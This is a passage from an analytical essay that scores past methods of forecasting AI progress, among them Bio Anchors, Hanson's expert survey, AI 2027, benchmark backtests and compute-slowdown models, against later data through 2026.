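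It is too early to judge that date, but the growth rates behind it can be checked. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, draws on a report card by John Crox, who compared the inputs of a related model with Epoch AI's later data. The forecasts for spending and the price of compute were close. Cotra did not account for training runs getting longer. The largest error was in algorithmic efficiency. Cotra expected it to improve by about 30% per year, while Epoch AI estimates that it improved threefold.

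Together, the inputs implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold per year, compared with 10.7-fold in Epoch AI's data. The next table separates the two sources of error by showing how long effective compute would take to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the growth the model required, if growth rates stayed constant.

| Inputs | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to grow by a factor of 10^12 |
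|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6× | 22 |
| Physical compute corrected | 4.7× | 18 |
| Algorithmic efficiency corrected | 8.3× | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7× | 12 |

Algorithmic efficiency accounts for about three-quarters of the forecast's error on a logarithmic scale. Physical compute grew about 1.3 times as fast per year as forecast, and leaving longer training runs out of the forecast would produce a gap of about that size.

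Cotra's rate came mainly from the 44-fold gain in image recognition, or 1.7-fold per year. Cotra then lowered it, reasoning that researchers could aim directly at a narrow test but not at AGI. Without that adjustment, growth in effective compute would have risen only to about 4.7-fold per year, so using image recognition as a guide caused more of the error than the adjustment did. Cotra had said that the rate was the input with the least research behind it.

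However, the threefold rate is uncertain. The 2026 experiments on small models found an improvement of only 1.57-fold per year, including gains from better data. If that figure also held for large models, Cotra's input would have been much less wrong, and something else would have to explain the fast progress since 2020.

Later versions of the forecast moved a long way:

| Forecast | Median date |
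|---|---|
| Cotra's model (2020) | 2050s |
| Cotra's revised view (2022) | 2040 |
| Tom Davidson's model, which adds AI speeding up AI research (2023) | 2043 |
| Epoch AI's extrapolation (2023) | 2029 |
| Davidson's model with Epoch AI's growth rates (2025) | 2030 |

Epoch AI forecast a slightly different event, AI with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution. It estimated the compute required from how a model's errors shrink with scale. Its baseline for algorithmic efficiency came from image recognition too, but was a 2.5-fold improvement per year. Its 80% interval ran from 2025 to 2084, which includes all the other medians in the table.

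Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now favour. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress. Using a range for algorithmic progress would have made early dates much more likely, as the table of corrections shows.

Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach. He distrusted the biological comparisons, and if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, he expected researchers to find a new kind of method sooner. A review at Astral Codex Ten judges that no such shift has happened, since scaling up existing methods has mostly worked, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates. One commenter on the review suspected that social pressure had pushed several forecasts of this period towards later dates, but admitted that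 this is hard to test. If so, correcting one input afterwards makes the model look more accurate than it would have been, because its builder might have changed other inputs to keep a respectable date.

### Asking experts how far their field has come

Robin Hanson's method starts from what researchers have achieved. *AI Progress Estimate* reports that from 2012 to 2017 he asked experts what share of the distance to human ability their own field of AI had covered in the previous twenty years. He asked about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, so that nobody could select only the areas that had since gone well.

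About 15 people answered, and most put progress toward human-level AI at 5–10% over twenty years. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away at past rates. At 5% every twenty years, the remaining 95% would take 380 years. In answers published by The Blaze, Hanson said AGI probably wouldn't arrive until 2150.

The method has failed most clearly on language. Claire Cardie, a specialist in the field, estimated that it had come 20% of the way in twenty years, which leaves 80 years from 2013. Henry Kautz's estimate of 10% leaves 180 years from 2016. Systems that grew out of language research now write software and prove theorems. The robotics estimates of 1% and 5% are harder to fault, since machines still struggle with many physical tasks.

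Hanson's method records the results of research effort but leaves out the effort itself. Suppose that every researcher-year brings the same amount of progress, and that the number of researchers grows at a steady rate. The time left after a first 5% in twenty years is then:

| Yearly growth in research effort | Years to cover the remaining 95% |
|---|---|
| None | 380 |
| 10% | 30 |
| 20% | 16 |

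Hanson could reply that most of his experts had noticed no acceleration. If effort had grown 10% a year, progress should have become almost seven times as fast over twenty years. Perhaps effort had grown more slowly, or new ideas had become harder to find. But in the later answers, David Kelley in 2015 and Kautz and Jeff Legault in 2016 reported that progress in data analysis, language and robotics had sped up in the previous two to five years. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* counts only one report of acceleration, so it seems to leave out these answers. A forecaster who had given the latest answers more weight would have had some warning that progress was speeding up.

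Another difficulty, raised in AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, is that a few fields might reach human level much earlier than the rest and be enough for AGI, or the important fields might not exist yet. For example, nobody in Hanson's survey could have reported twenty years of progress in large language models, because the field was not that old.

A more recent forecast, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses research effort directly. In it, AI agents speed up AI research until they take it over. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace their scenario had predicted. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July.

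The estimated speed-up of research lagged behind the scenario, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their starting estimate, for early 2025. Forecasters can't yet measure this speed-up reliably, even for the past, and it has a large effect on their dates. Slowing the whole scenario to 65% of its original pace puts the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Also allowing for slower growth in compute and human labour moves that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

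### A backtest of release date against compute

When forecasts are scored one at a time, the results depend a lot on chance. A backtest is more systematic because it fits a method to older data only and checks its predictions against later results. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six ways of predicting benchmark scores, using 38 language models and six benchmarks.

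They sorted the models by release date into four groups of roughly equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The simplest methods predict a score directly, with an S-shaped curve

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ax + b))),

where x is either the release date or the logarithm of training compute, and a and b come from the data. The other methods first use a straight line to predict a model's general ability, and then use an S-shaped curve to turn ability into a score. One measure of ability was an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The other, called PC-1, is a single number that captures most of the variation in benchmark scores.

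For the leading models at each point, the typical errors in percentage points (root mean square) were:

| Method | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts based on release date gave the best results, although compute did very slightly better in the direct method. There were few leading models to test, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the smaller differences mean little.

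When Pimpale and colleagues tested direct prediction on all the models, not just the leading ones, compute became the more accurate basis, with an error of 10.2 points against 14.6 for release date. Developers release small and large models in the same month, and a forecast based only on date gives both the same predicted score. Compute is therefore better for predicting how good a particular model will be, if the figure is known, while release date works at least as well for predicting the best model available.

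Incomplete data may also have made forecasts based on compute less accurate. Pimpale and colleagues adjusted for models with an unusual balance between size and amount of training text, but they counted only the compute used in the first stage of training. They left out later stages and the extra computation used when a model answers.

For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the release date and Elo, because developers no longer publish the training compute of most leading models. On the first condition of the test, compute had failed before the comparison began. In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast the same benchmarks for the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports the survey's median forecasts and the actual results, which also make it possible to score the date-based method:

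| Benchmark | Forecast from release date, for January 2026 | Median human forecast, for end of 2025 | Best result by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; experts score 1) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The date-based method was slightly more accurate than people on the first two benchmarks and much less accurate on the third, RE-Bench. Its forecasts for the first two assume that developers work hard to get the best from a model. For simple set-ups, it predicted only 54% and 55%. The RE-Bench comparison is less fair because Pimpale and colleagues had only results from simple set-ups, and the 2025 result covers five of the seven tasks.

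The forecasters had expected RE-Bench scores to reach the expert level around December 2026, with a 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033. Scores reached that level at least a year earlier than expected, but still within the interval. The forecasters had also warned that their method might be too conservative because it did not account for reasoning models, which use more computation to answer.

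### What slower compute growth would do

Extrapolating by date assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue. If chip supply or money runs short, a forecaster needs to know what progress depends on. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model for this case with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ × A^(−β)

Y is METR's time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is the compute used for experiments. F is an unknown function. The second equation is the research production function with experiments as the only input, so extra researchers make no difference.

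When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. If training and experiments keep the same shares of all research and development (R&D) compute, it follows that

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute,

where γ is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. Both the horizon and R&D compute had grown at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant as well. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve that of the horizon, and a doubling time of seven months would become fourteen.

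Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation in log time horizon within each combination of family and benchmark. That rose to 95% after they adjusted for the balance between each model's size and its amount of training text. The check supports one part of the theory but does not test whether experiments or people drive better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence limited, and some of the curves flattened at the top.

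Under OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, the model's forecast for when AI agents will complete month-long tasks half the time moves from 2029 to 2033. The forecast for an 80% success rate moves back seven years. Higher targets are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

Those dates are years away, but OpenAI's recent spending allows a rough early check. Epoch AI estimates that the company's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If each dollar also bought 1.35 times as much computing, R&D compute grew about 2.4-fold. In the earlier data, both compute and time horizons grew about 3.3-fold per year. Under the model, the doubling time for horizons should therefore lengthen from seven months to about nine, but more recent estimates put it at four. One year of uncertain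 spending figures can't refute a theory about long-run growth, but there is no sign so far that horizons follow compute so closely.

Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version in which researchers matter. If λ/β is 1 and experiments and labour contribute equally to better algorithms, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to 1.5 times the growth rate of compute plus 0.5 times that of labour. If compute and labour had been growing at the same rate and only compute growth halved, the horizon would keep 62.5% of its former growth rate instead of 50%. If labour growth halved too, the horizon's growth rate would also halve.

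### Why past data can't easily separate the measures

Leading developers bought more chips, spent more money and hired more people in the same years. In Pimpale and colleagues' data, a straight line based on either compute or release date explained over 91% of the variation in the leading models' general ability in every case. Compute and release date rose together so steadily that forecasters can't tell from these data which one matters.

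Suppose that each year compute grows 4.2-fold, the number of researchers grows 1.5-fold, and capability rises by one unit. The whole rise could come from compute, at 0.70 units for each increase of one in its natural logarithm, or from researchers, at 2.5 units for each increase of one in the natural logarithm of their number. Both explanations fit the past exactly, but if compute stopped growing while hiring continued as before, capability would stop rising under the first and keep rising at the same rate under the second.

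Telling the measures apart requires cases where they move in different directions. This happened in 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February and GPT-5 in August.

| | From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Compute in the final run | Probably fell |
| OpenAI's yearly R&D compute spending | Rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion |
| Performance on coding, search and many other useful tasks | Rose |

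A forecaster who used only final-run compute would have expected GPT-5 to be the weaker model. It was not, which Epoch AI attributes to new methods for the later stage of training, in which models learn to reason. Before September 2024, developers typically put about 100 times as much compute into the first stage as into the later one. With the new methods, they could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the first-stage compute. In Epoch AI's example, the first stage would cost $20 million instead of $200 million, while the later stage would still cost $2 million.

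OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have needed more experiments, more training data and more time than the company had, with competitors such as Anthropic ahead in coding. The final run therefore used less compute partly because of experiments that its compute figure doesn't include.

Time horizons kept rising in the two and a half years after GPT-4, although most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Fivefold growth per year, Epoch AI's estimate for the largest runs, would have given a 56-fold increase over that period. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no leading company had yet done a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5, though they were very unsure.

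GPT-5 is good evidence against relying on final-run compute alone, but it doesn't show which of the other measures is best. Development compute rose, but OpenAI's researchers also had six more months to work, and a forecast based on calendar time would also have predicted a better model. No one outside OpenAI can tell how much of the $9 billion went into GPT-5.

Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5 because the later stage of training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. If final runs do get larger again, the two kinds of compute will resume rising together and become harder to separate.

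### Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

The writer Benjamin Todd made a broader comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), checking his own forecasts and those of several groups against events in the 18 months up to October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better. He found company leaders slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

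| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
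| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes in extending trends. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had often forecast a rate halfway between the old one and the new one. He had also compared gains in benchmark scores by percentage points, although going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

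The S-shaped curve from the backtest handles the units correctly, but its forecast depends on the starting point. The best score on FrontierMath was 2% in late 2024, until OpenAI's model o3 raised it to 24% that December. A year later it was 41%. Extending the curve nine months beyond that gives 91% if it starts from 2%, but only 55% if it starts from 24%. The actual score was 94%. Calendar extrapolation is therefore hard for other measures to beat, but it doesn't give a single forecast.

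Todd's scoring ranks groups of people, and most of them didn't say whether they had extrapolated from dates, compute or research effort. Company leaders may have done well because they could see unreleased models and knew how many chips were coming. They may also have predicted fast progress, as they often do, during a period when progress was fast. Nearly all the errors over the eighteen months went the same way, so it isn't possible to tell from them whether the leaders were skilled or habitually optimistic.

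The results also depend on what people were predicting. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on total economic output and employment by this point. Even Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic. A measure that predicts test scores well may still predict poorly how much people will pay for the models or what work they will give them.
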